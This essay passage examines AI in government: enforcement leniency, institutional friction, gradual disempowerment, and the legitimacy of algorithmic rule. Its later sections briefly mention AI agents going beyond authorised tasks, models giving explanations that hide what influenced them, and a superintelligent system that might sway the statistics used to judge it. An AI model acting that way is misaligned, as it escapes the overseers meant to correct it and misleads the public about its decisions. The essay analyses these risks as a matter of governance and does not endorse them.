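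Automation can reduce this bias but not eliminate it. *Speeding into the Future* summarises the case for speed cameras, whose advocates say that they also spare minority drivers contact with officers who might use a stop as an excuse for a search. In Chicago, Wenfei Xu and colleagues (2024) used mobile phone data to estimate who was driving on each street. On streets where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of police stops. The comparison isn't exact, because officers stop people for many reasons besides speeding. Cameras can still be unfair if a city puts most of them in poor areas, or on wide roads that encourage people to drive fast.

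Leniency can make roads less safe even when it is impartial. In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Gonçalves and Mello (2023) studied 1.69 million Florida speeding tickets and compared drivers stopped by strict and lenient officers on the same patrols. Raising the fine by $125 reduced the chance of another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points and made a crash slightly less likely. Officers tended to save the full fine for the drivers most likely to reoffend, which seems fair, but those drivers responded least to it. If every ticketed driver had paid the full fine, the reoffending rate would have been about 2.2% lower. Gonçalves and Mello leave open whether this modest gain would be worth giving up the officers' idea of fairness.

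The studies of race are more damaging to the case for discretion. Leniency that depends on what an official thinks of you protects you least when officials dislike people like you, which is when you need tolerance most. But this evidence doesn't mean that a government must punish everything it detects. It could, for example, set speed cameras to allow every driver the same ten-mile-an-hour margin.

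### Two readers and one book

A government could go further and give everyone an explicit right to make certain private choices. Such rights can conflict with giving people what they want. Amartya Sen, whose theorem about rankings and individual rights came up earlier, illustrated the conflict in 1970 with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The novel's British publisher had been tried for obscenity ten years before.

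Sen's two characters are called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Each of them now decides about their own reading. Prude chooses not to read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Lewd chooses to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. A government that tries to respect the two private choices and the shared preference therefore has no best option, because whichever it picks, another is better by one of its own principles.

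One reply is that Prude and Lewd could make a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it, and each would have given up a right voluntarily. Sen answered that both would be tempted to cheat, and that somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages. Such checking seemed far-fetched in 1970, but a state with cheap automated surveillance could do it, which makes the contract a less attractive way to protect liberty.

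Another reply is to ignore preferences about other people's lives. If Prude's opinion counts only for Prude's reading, and Lewd's only for Lewd's, then Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and the conflict disappears. This is close to what most people mean by tolerance. But it is hard to decide which preferences to ignore. A neighbour who objects to your prayers is meddling, but one who objects to your drums at three in the morning is not, and people disagree about many cases in between. Somebody would have to decide these cases for an AI system that maximised the satisfaction of preferences.

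The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen was wrong to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. In Nozick's view, rights remove some options from collective choice, and society chooses among the rest. Lewd may read the book, and the government has no authority to interfere just because he and Prude would both have preferred something else. Nozick's view is consistent, but it accepts Sen's point that protecting private choices sometimes means refusing an outcome that everyone prefers.

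### Writing tolerance into law

Tolerance written into law has a great advantage over tolerance that depends on an official's mood, because anybody can claim it. A legislature can repeal a pointless ban, set a margin below which nobody is fined, or waive penalties for people with a good excuse. It can also limit the amount of enforcement. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a legal cap on the number of searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. The police would then have to choose their targets carefully even if technology made each search almost free. A cap alone would not stop them from carrying out all their searches in one neighbourhood, so the law would also need a rule about how they choose targets.

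Written rules can't provide everything that lax enforcement does. Drivers who know about an official ten-mile-an-hour margin may treat it as the new speed limit. Legislators also can't list every good excuse in advance. This second problem has shrunk since Hartzog and colleagues described automated systems as completely predictable, because a language model can read a person's explanation and judge whether it is reasonable. It could also record every excuse it accepted, which would let auditors check for racial bias much more easily than they can with a police officer's unrecorded warnings. But if the same model judged every excuse in the country, someone whose reasons it failed to understand could not hope for a more sympathetic official next time.

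Politics is a harder obstacle. People will often ignore conduct that they would never vote to permit, as Connecticut's legislators did for decades. If a government has to state exactly what it will tolerate, an unpopular minority may gain a clear right or lose the inattention that had protected it. The result depends on how the vote would go, so the change is riskier for people the majority dislikes.

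Lenient rules also do not protect privacy by themselves. Suppose the benefits office lets claimants keep the first £20 a week of unreported earnings. The AI system still reads the egg seller's bank account every night to check that she has earned only £10. She pays no penalty, but the office now knows where she shops and who sends her money. The three inspectors never had time to find this out. To give her the same privacy by law, Parliament would have to restrict what the system may examine as well as what it may punish.

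## What does resistance inside government protect?

A law that stopped the benefits office from reading the egg seller's bank account would still depend on people to obey it. Suppose a minister asks the office for the names of all claimants who have given money to a protest movement. Today the request would pass through several officials. One might ask for it in writing, another might consult a lawyer, and a third might tell a journalist. An AI system with access to every account could produce an accurate list in a minute. The minister could do more harm with a more accurate list.

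### Algocracy and algoarchy

The legal scholar Michael Livermore argues in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that liberal democracies depend on friction, the delay and resistance a decision meets inside institutions before it takes effect. Officials argue with their superiors, judges block orders, and administrators demand justifications or stall. Livermore thinks even an elected government should meet some resistance from the people who work for it, because this slows down hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Economists usually treat such resistance as a fault, because they expect agents to carry out the wishes of the people who hired them.

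In his account, an algorithm always follows its instructions. If a government replaces officials with algorithms, the people who instruct the algorithms no longer have to persuade anyone, even if every decision is accurate and unbiased. Improving the algorithms doesn't help, because better algorithms make it harder to justify keeping the officials.

Other writers use "algocracy" for rule by algorithm in general, but Livermore reserves it for systems that support administration inside genuinely human institutions. In what he calls an "algoarchy", the places where people could resist are gone, and a few people at the top can use the whole power of the state without interruption. Putting a human in the loop is not enough to prevent this. If the benefits office employed 200 people to sit alone and approve the system's decisions one by one, Livermore would consider their control merely formal,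 because they could not dispute a policy together.

Livermore accepts that some friction is not worth keeping. Albania's government has promised to hand over its public contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year, to the virtual minister Diella. Livermore thinks relying on an algorithm may be defensible there, because corruption is a known problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task. But he adds that officials sometimes use contracts to bring a new community into political life, or to build alliances that could challenge the governing coalition, and that fixed criteria in software might prevent this. This is the least convincing part of his argument, because an official who gives work to allies to build a rival power base is doing something very close to the favouritism the reform is supposed to end.

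Human institutions also resist less reliably than Livermore's argument suggests. Robodebt went ahead despite the advice of Australian government lawyers. At other times officials resist orders they ought to obey. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to admit them, and President Eisenhower had to send in the army. The argument for friction therefore has to rest on the much older idea that a minister whom nobody can stop is dangerous, rather than on officials being wiser than ministers.

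### Friction in the American constitution

In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, a postmaster in Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that the framers had separated powers "not to promote efficiency, but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", and that they had relied on friction between the branches to save people from autocracy.

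According to Brandeis, dismissing officials freely had led to gross inefficiency. Presidents removed 156 of their civilian appointees between 1789 and 1829, and 4,554 in the next forty years. The government had grown in the meantime, but Andrew Jackson's administration had also dismissed many postmasters to give their jobs to its supporters, and the postmasters who remained were afraid to seem lukewarm. In this case, letting officials object safely would probably have improved the mail service as well.

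The U.S. Supreme Court later came closer to Brandeis's view of efficiency in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. The Attorney General allowed him to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives overruled this under a law that let either chamber of Congress veto such decisions. The Court struck down the veto because a measure with the force of law must pass both chambers and go to the president. Writing for the majority, Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the veto was a convenient shortcut, but said the framers "ranked other values higher than efficiency". They had lived under a government whose arbitrary acts went unchecked, and they deliberately chose slow procedures.

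But the legislative veto was also a form of friction. Congress had put 295 similar provisions into 196 statutes since 1932, partly to regain some control over agencies to which it had delegated power. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that modern government needed this flexibility to keep the branches in balance, as Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* explains. A Cato Institute article reports that many people saw the ruling as a dramatic shift of power from Congress to the presidency. The Court had made it easier for the executive to act alone by making it harder for Congress to act. Because an obstacle for one institution may free another, a constitution can't simply have more or less friction overall.

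### Power that people can challenge

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps distinguish useful resistance from obstruction. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master may never receive a harsh order, but is still unfree, because the kindness lasts only as long as the master chooses. Pettit calls this domination. On his view, an AI system that pays every claimant correctly could still leave them dominated if a minister could change its rules and nobody could prevent it.

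Pettit's remedy is to divide power among bodies that can check each other, and to give people effective ways to contest what the government does. This supports only part of Livermore's case. A caseworker who can lose a file out of spite also has the power to interfere at will, so this kind of resistance makes claimants less free. By Pettit's standard, resistance protects freedom when it forces those in power to take account of the people they affect.

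The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and later books that conflict is a permanent part of politics, and that every settlement leaves out people who wanted something else. In her view, democratic institutions can turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to take part. If the main parties agree on everything, she expects the anger to find a more dangerous outlet. One of her examples is Austria, where two large parties shared out power and public jobs for much of the postwar period, and the far-right Freedom Party won 27% of the vote in 1999.

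A government that optimised a single objective would have no room for adversaries. Officials in a transport department and an environment department may fight over a new road, which gives both sides of the public dispute somebody to speak for them inside the state. Chantal Mouffe links the rise of Austria's Freedom Party to the lack of open conflict between the main parties, but it had other causes, including hostility to immigration, and she writes mainly about parties and movements. Her argument is a better reason to protect open conflict over goals in parliament than to preserve every slow office.

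### Why governments need people

Pettit and Mouffe both wrote about states that needed large numbers of people to run them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks what would happen if AI ended this need. It argues that citizens influence the state explicitly, through voting and other forms of participation, and implicitly, because the state needs their labour, taxes and cooperation. Rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights, even when they did not value democracy.

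Suppose a government collects £50 billion a month, of which £40 billion comes from taxes on people's work. If half of the workforce goes on strike, the government loses £20 billion a month and has to negotiate. Now suppose AI companies pay £45 billion and workers only £5 billion. The same strike costs the government £2.5 billion a month, so it can wait for the strike to end.

AI could weaken the need for loyal police and soldiers in the same way. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed forces were ready to stop them, but local commanders could not get clear instructions from Berlin and decided not to attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated forces might have followed their standing orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI surveillance could also let a government prevent such a protest.

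They expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Governments might see the danger and automate anyway, for fear of falling behind other countries. The obvious remedies could make things worse. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

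The main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman are relevant mainly because their governments provide many services to citizens but give them little power to change the government. This is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear from a prosperous AI state. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says instead that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is far from true of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

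It is less clear that oil caused this. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil makes countries less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Norway is an imperfect test, though, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

Pensioners fit the theory less well. In many democracies they do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. Their rights may be safe only because they live among workers the state needs, but nobody has observed a state that needs hardly anyone, so there is no way to check. The argument also assumes that AI will replace most human work. It gives good reasons to worry about that future, but we can't use it to predict whether voting rights would lose their force, or how quickly.

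Elections could weaken even if most people kept their jobs. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people judge policies using what they learned at work. At a port, a customs specialist can assess a new inspection rule, but only a coordinator knows enough about ships, inspections and railways to assess an expansion of the whole port. Employers pay for knowledge that helps production but have no reason to pay for its value at elections, so an efficient economy may train too few people to understand complicated policies.

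In the model, AI that replaces specialists moves people into coordinating jobs and improves their understanding, while AI that replaces coordinators does the opposite. Firms may choose to replace coordinators for a small gain in output even when replacing specialists would be better for society. Bonomi's survey evidence is only descriptive and does not test the link to elections. But if the model is right, a government that automated its coordinators would also lose the officials best able to see the flaws in a large plan.

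### The case against delay

Many people who want a more active government think that it already meets too much resistance. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Nicholas Bagley (2019) argues that American lawyers instinctively trust procedure more than the evidence justifies. Each compulsory study, consultation or review takes staff away from other work, and the delay gives opponents time to lobby or to wait for an election that brings in friendlier officials. About one in three court challenges to American agencies succeeds on some ground, so agencies spend time protecting themselves against lawsuits and avoid ambitious rules that might provoke them.

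A study that Bagley cites suggests that these procedures can help industries control their regulators, although lawyers often defend them as a protection against that. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. The agency had to publish each proposal and invite comments from anyone. Industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. While the agency was still deciding what to propose, industry groups had 170 times as many meetings, letters and calls with it as public interest groups did.

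The more comments a rule attracted, the more likely the agency was to weaken it. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the change, since the most contentious rules may also have had the most faults. But Bagley describes a plausible mechanism. Although everyone has the same right to comment, companies with the most lawyers have an advantage, because an agency must answer any comment that a court might later consider important. These companies can overwhelm the agency with technical objections that only they can afford to produce, and the agency may then prefer a weaker rule to years in court.

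The problem gets worse as approvals accumulate. If ten bodies must each agree to a project, and each independently says yes 90% of the time, only about 35% of projects will be approved. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls such bodies "veto players" and argues that policy becomes harder to change as their number grows and their views diverge. Developers proposed SunZia, a power line that will carry wind energy from New Mexico, in 2006 but could not begin construction until 2023. In Berkeley, a court held up housing for about 1,100 students in 2023, partly because the university had not studied how much noise the students would make. Delay can also deprive people of aid. The Government Accountability Office found that almost 110,000 Americans died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on an appeal for disability benefits. Some would have lost their appeals, but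 others probably died without money they were owed.

However, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted American regulations over several decades and found that agencies were still issuing many of them, fairly quickly. Bagley replies that they mostly counted everyday rules, while delay mainly affects the important ones, and that an agency may issue several weak rules because it can't get a strong one through. His view has become influential. According to the Niskanen Center, "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka have adopted it to argue that rules meant to keep government accountable now prevent it from achieving progressive goals.

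Bagley criticises the formal steps that the law imposes on agencies, which are a narrower category than Livermore's friction. He says that Congress, the president and the officials themselves would still restrain government without these steps. A state could therefore cut many compulsory reviews and keep officials who can object. The two would still disagree about the courts, since Livermore counts judges who block orders among the safeguards, and Bagley thinks that judicial review often does more harm than good.

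Bagley also shows that procedure restrains some uses of power much more than others. An American agency must justify a new rule at length, but it can usually stop enforcing an old one without justifying the decision. During Donald Trump's first term, enforcement against polluters fell sharply and courts could do little about it. Automation could make this kind of inaction easier. A minister who wanted to pay fewer benefits might need Parliament to change who qualifies, but could quietly tell the AI system to stop reminding people to claim.

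### Could AI systems resist?

Companies train their language models to refuse some requests, so Livermore's claim that an algorithm always obeys is too simple. AI agents can also go beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators have not authorised. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, mentions one such incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because that kind of disobedience protects nobody, a government would have to design its systems to resist particular abuses, and then prevent itself from switching the resistance off.

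One design would give each branch of government its own AI. Ball, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that free societies should check "power against power", as the American founders intended, so that no small group can dominate the rest. He doesn't specify how, but the ministry's AI could run the benefits office, Parliament's could inspect its rules and records, and a court's could help judges with appeals. Parliament's AI could begin by checking whether the office's software follows the statute. I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law* warns that whoever translates the law into code, whether the executive or a private supplier, may do it in a way the legislature never intended.

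This arrangement could answer much of Bagley's complaint, because an AI inspector might finish in an hour a review that now takes a year. But each branch would need to control its own system's budget, training and access to files. If one company supplied all three branches, anyone who controlled its updates could weaken every check at once, even if the systems never made the same mistake.

Separate AI systems for Parliament and the ministry would also lack motives of their own. The American founders expected politicians to defend their institutions out of personal ambition. Parliament's AI would challenge the ministry only as far as its instructions allowed, and if one party controlled both institutions, that party could instruct Parliament's system not to investigate. Human inspectors might also give in to the party, but some would worry about their reputation, their conscience or a future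 government's inquiry.

Another design would have the system refuse unlawful orders, which might have stopped Robodebt. The system would refuse immediately and could automatically send auditors a record of the refusal, whereas a human whistleblower may hesitate for months and lose their job.

But refusal is easier to remove from one system than from a large staff. Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 100 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The real chance is lower, because they may all fear the same boss. Still, a minister who wanted to be sure of obedience would have to replace or frighten a lot of people, and others would probably notice. With a single AI system, the minister might only have to change its instructions. Governments may also prefer not to buy a system that refuses.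 Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI officials would appeal to states partly because they lack independent power bases and personal convictions.

A law could forbid the minister to alter the system without the agreement of Parliament or a court. It would still have to specify who decides whether an order is unlawful. If the system decides, it gains a veto over elected ministers that nobody can challenge. If the minister decides, the system's refusal is only advice. The best arrangement is probably for the system to stop and send the dispute to a human judge, with a short deadline so that the system can't delay lawful policies for years. The judge would need a secure job and staff who understood the benefits office well enough to question the output of both sides' systems.

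These designs would help institutions check each other, but they would not make the state need its citizens again. Parliament's system and the ministry's could each do its job faithfully even if neither institution needed anyone's work or taxes. To preserve some of that dependence, a government would have to keep people in some jobs it could automate, for example as police officers who can refuse to fire on a crowd, or as senior caseworkers who must approve any change to the office's rules. Routine payments would not need the caseworkers' approval. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such measures cost, the stronger the incentive to avoid them, especially if rival countries don't adopt them. Countries might therefore need to agree on which jobs to keep, as they sometimes agree to limit weapons.

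## Would an AI government have a right to rule, and would people accept it?

Suppose every safeguard in the benefits office works. The AI system rarely makes a mistake, Parliament's inspectors have checked its rules, and no minister can misuse it. The system orders the egg seller to repay £200. The sum is correct, but she may still want to know what gives the system the right to demand it.

Whether an AI government would have a right to rule is a question of moral legitimacy. Whether people would believe it has that right is a question of sociological legitimacy. A government can have one kind without the other. Crowds may adore a dictator who stole an election, and a fairly elected government may face a tax revolt. So we can't use a poll to prove that an AI government would have the right to rule, or a philosophical argument to show that people would accept one.

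### Experts and bosses

The instrumental case for AI government gives power to whoever would produce the best results. The philosopher David Estlund laid out a version of this argument in order to reject it. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, restates it in four steps:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by whether they reach the better ones.
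2. In any society, some people know more than others about which outcomes these are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the power.
4. Therefore, government is more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite controls it.

Estlund accepts that some people understand politics better than others, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", a term Rost (2026) also uses in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. In Estlund's view, political power needs a justification that the people under it can understand and could not reasonably reject. Any group that claimed to be the wisest would fail this test, even if the claim was true, because others could reasonably suspect it of undetected biases.

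An AI system might be able to answer people's suspicions better than a human elite could, up to a point. Auditors could test it on 10,000 old claims with known answers and publish the results, which would be a good reply to anyone who suspected it of miscalculating. But a record of accuracy would not settle choices between values, such as setting the city's speed limit, so people who disagreed with those choices could still reasonably suspect the system of bias.

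### The threat of algocracy

Danaher argues that algorithms create a similar problem even if no human elite is in charge. He holds that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, he argues, and so threatens the legitimacy of government.

He defends the first premise by arguing that if only results counted, a court might be able to justify cruelty to witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts. But he doesn't think only the procedure counts either, since a respectful process can still produce a terrible decision. Because both matter, a gain in one may be worth a loss in the other. He therefore calls algocracy a threat to legitimacy rather than concluding that every automated decision is illegitimate.

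He sets a fairly high standard of understanding. Because the state can force taxpayers to pay, they should be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders. Telling them that the system does this isn't enough, but they needn't follow every line of code.

He illustrates the second premise with the way Amazon stocks some of its warehouses. People would normally put books with books, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, so a kettle may sit beside a novel. This reduces waste and speeds up the turnover of stock. Everybody knows what the system is for, but no worker could find anything without the software's directions.

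Danaher fears that government could develop in the same way, through a series of individually sensible steps. Secrecy laws protect many systems, machine learning can produce rules that even programmers can't explain, and each new program runs on top of others written by different teams. Even if the programmers understood the whole system, citizens would depend on them, and Estlund's objection to rule by experts would apply.

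### Resisting it or living with it

Danaher still doesn't recommend rejecting these systems. Software that collects data is already everywhere, often unnoticed, and the benefits can be large. An understaffed tax office misses connections between financial records, and an algorithm that finds them brings in money for public services. The algorithm's decisions may also be less biased than an official's, although they can reflect the biases of its designers.

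He considers four ways of keeping people involved and has doubts about all of them. The most familiar is the right to have a human review an automated decision. European data protection law included a version of this right in 1995, as does the regulation that replaced that law in 2018. But the reviewer may not understand the system, and if only specialists do, the public has to trust the specialists. Another is to improve human minds with drugs or implants, but modest improvements would not help much against a system that works with billions of data points. Citizens could also record officials as closely as officials record them, but a recording of a decision doesn't explain it.

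The last possibility is that everyone has an AI assistant. This is much more practical than it was in 2016, since a claimant can now show a decision letter to a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. Some of Danaher's objections still apply. The office has far more data than the claimant does, she depends on the company that built the assistant, and she may follow its advice without understanding her case any better. He mentions that top players could be at a disadvantage in human-computer chess teams because they overruled the computer too often. But the claimant only has to find the error in her own file, which is much easier than understanding the whole system.

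He concludes that the best hope is to combine a law allowing only reviewable systems with technology that helps ordinary people understand them. He expects the law to be relatively easy to write, but is much less confident that the technology will arrive in time.

### Are human officials easier to understand?

Existing governments may not meet Danaher's standard either. A 2010 review of sentencing research by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer found that the reasons judges gave for their decisions did not reliably show what had influenced them. In some of the studies, judges deciding bail listed many considerations but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters also know little about how officials make decisions, and a voter who spent months finding out would have almost no chance of changing an election. If we accept human government despite this, it seems unfair to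 reject a more accurate AI system because people don't understand it.

This is a good reason to treat understanding as one consideration among several. But a higher court can test whether a judge's stated reasons support the sentence, whatever the judge was actually thinking, and other judges may not share the same hidden habits. If a single AI system decided every case, there would be no other judges whose habits might differ.

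Opacity may also be a smaller problem than Danaher suggests. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many systems use simple models people can read, such as decision trees, and that researchers have found promising ways to explain the outputs of complex models. The benefits office could use a language model to read claimants' letters, then apply a short published rule to decide their claims. Simple models are sometimes less accurate, but a benefits office has less need of a complex model because Parliament has already decided who qualifies.

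*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque decision-making undermines a government's legitimacy only when it leads the government to violate its obligations to the public or the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the way officials are, so the standards people use to judge human government may apply to them with less force. Opponents of rule by algorithm would then need a different argument.

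The first part of this seems right. If the office owes the egg seller a reason for taking £200, opacity matters because it deprives her of that reason. The second part helps AI government less than it appears to. Even if software has no obligations, the minister who installed it does, and handing the decision to something that can't owe the seller a reason looks like a way for the minister to escape those obligations. Only a system with final authority would have no minister behind it, and even then somebody must have given it that authority.

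### Would a good explanation be enough?

A modern language model could tell the egg seller in plain words which payments it had counted and which rule it had applied, and answer as many questions as she liked. This would remove much of Danaher's worry about understanding, as long as the explanation was true. Language models sometimes give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced them. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but justified their choice without mentioning the pattern.

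The first premise also requires that people take part in decisions, and even a true explanation doesn't ensure that. A tyrant could explain every decree clearly and honestly while giving people no say in it.

Explaining a decision only to the person it affects may not be enough either. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that their government is legitimate, so those in power owe explanations to the whole community. Even if a letter satisfies the egg seller, her neighbours can't tell from it whether the office treats people like her fairly.

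Some explanations also direct attention away from the rule. A "counterfactual" explanation might tell her that she could have kept the money if she had earned £5 less. This is useful for next time, but doesn't help her judge whether the limit is reasonable. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that counterfactuals and transparency both promise to empower people but create problematic relationships of dependence. Pamuk wants explanations to help the public scrutinise those in power.

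To appeal, the egg seller would need an explanation, the evidence the system used, and a chance to challenge it, for example by showing that the £200 was a loan from her brother. Someone who neither built nor runs the system would need access to its records and the power to overturn the decision, preferably before the office took her money. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes keeping logs, making each step of a decision traceable, and giving public bodies clear duties even when they rely on a private supplier. Without a record of how the system handled the seller's claim, a judge would struggle to tell what had gone wrong, even with thousands of pages of code.

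Courts have differed over how much secrecy to allow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing, even though its developer kept the method a trade secret. As Rost explains, the court required warnings about the program's limitations and said judges could consider its estimate but not let it determine the sentence.

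A Dutch court was stricter with a system for detecting welfare fraud. *The contractual vacuum* reports that the District Court of The Hague found that the system violated the right to private life, because its interference with that right was not transparent and foreseeable enough. The ruling protected everyone the system might have investigated, including people who did not know it existed.

Individual appeals can't by themselves correct a faulty rule for everyone it affected. If a rule wrongly takes money from 1,000 claimants and 50 of them appeal and win, the other 950 still don't get their money back. To help them, the tribunal would need the power to make the office correct the rule and reopen every case it had affected.

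### When nobody can check the ruler

Rost considers a superintelligent system with a constitutionally limited job, such as verifying that countries comply with a treaty. This is a much harder case than a benefits rule, which a tribunal can understand. In this scenario, human institutions can override or dissolve the system and must renew its mandate periodically, and the system at least tries to do its job.

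Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of the reasoning but no human mind could follow it. COMPAS was only opaque, and better research may make other opaque systems easier to read. Incomprehensibility is more serious because, if a system governs well by reasoning in ways that people can't, limiting it to reasoning they can follow would remove its advantage.

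People may be able to check an AI's decisions even when they could not have made them, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. No manager could work out the best rota for 5,000 nurses by hand, but staff could check that every shift has enough people. A treaty monitor could likewise show everyone a photograph of a banned weapon. Checking is hardest for decisions such as how to reorganise an economy over thirty years, where nobody can check the answer in time to choose another.

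People might instead trust the system because of its record. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, you can sensibly follow a pharmacist's instructions without understanding the chemistry. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, but it works only if people can judge the record independently. A superintelligent system might change so much at once that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and influence the statistics people used to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about.

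Central banks show how oversight usually works when experts know more than their overseers. Politicians may not fully follow a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a different one. One of these checks can weaken without weakening the others. Rost argues that they would all weaken together under a superintelligent system, because each depends on people's ability to judge the system's work.

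This problem could get worse if the system did its first job well, because elected legislatures would then have a good reason to give it more jobs, one at a time. Voters could approve each step and still end up with very little left to decide.

These tests come from democratic theory. Rost argues that even existing institutions get mixed results on them, and that some of an incomprehensible ruler's failures have possible remedies. For example, a government could divide authority among several systems that check each other, and limit it to areas where people can judge the results for themselves.

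### What people say they would accept

People seem to object less to AI governing with politicians than to AI governing alone. Starke and Lünich (2021) tested this in an online experiment with 572 people, reported in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. They compared decisions about the European Union's budget made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by both together. Respondents judged how democratic each arrangement was, how good its process was and how good its results would be.

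Respondents rated the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide without AI, as the most democratic. On process and results, Starke and Lünich found no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI, though with fewer than 200 people for each arrangement they could have missed a small one. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Nobody in the experiment had to live with the budget, but it still suggests that people care a great deal about involving elected politicians.

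A survey from the same period seems to point the other way. For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some national MPs' seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. According to NBC Washington, 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against. Opposition was 69% in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021).

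The survey's figures don't fully support Protothema's headline. A sample of around 2,000 Europeans has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so 51% is not a clear majority. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, so each country's result has a margin of about six points. Germans may therefore have been evenly divided.

The wording is a bigger problem, because it combines two proposals: cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to an AI. Somebody who thinks there are too many politicians could say yes without caring what replaces them. Oscar Jonsson of IE University told CNBC that belief in democracy had been declining for decades and that people thought politics was getting worse, according to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). If that explains the answers, they are better evidence of distrust in politicians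 than of support for AI. A better survey would include a question about cutting the same number of seats without giving them to an AI, to show whether the AI adds to the proposal's appeal.

The question also left some human members in parliament. If AI held a tenth of the seats, it could not pass a law without human votes. Support was lower when the researchers asked about something closer to AI rule. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that in 2019, only one in four people across eight European countries said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The two surveys covered different countries, so the difference in support may not be entirely due to whether humans keep the final say, but the pattern is consistent with the EU experiment.

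People may also trust AI with some decisions and not others. A 2020 survey by Natali Helberger and colleagues found that Dutch people tended to expect automated decisions to be fairer than human ones, yet most Dutch respondents to the 2021 survey opposed giving AI seats in parliament. A person could reasonably want a machine to apply the rules for housing benefit but people to write them. All these studies predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, and opinions may have changed now that so many people have used AI.

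### A good system that people reject

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy in the sociological sense, because the people under it may not accept that whoever chose its objectives had the right to do so. A benefits office using such an AI could pay every claim correctly and still face protests, lawsuits and claimants who refuse to share their data, until the government could no longer use the system.

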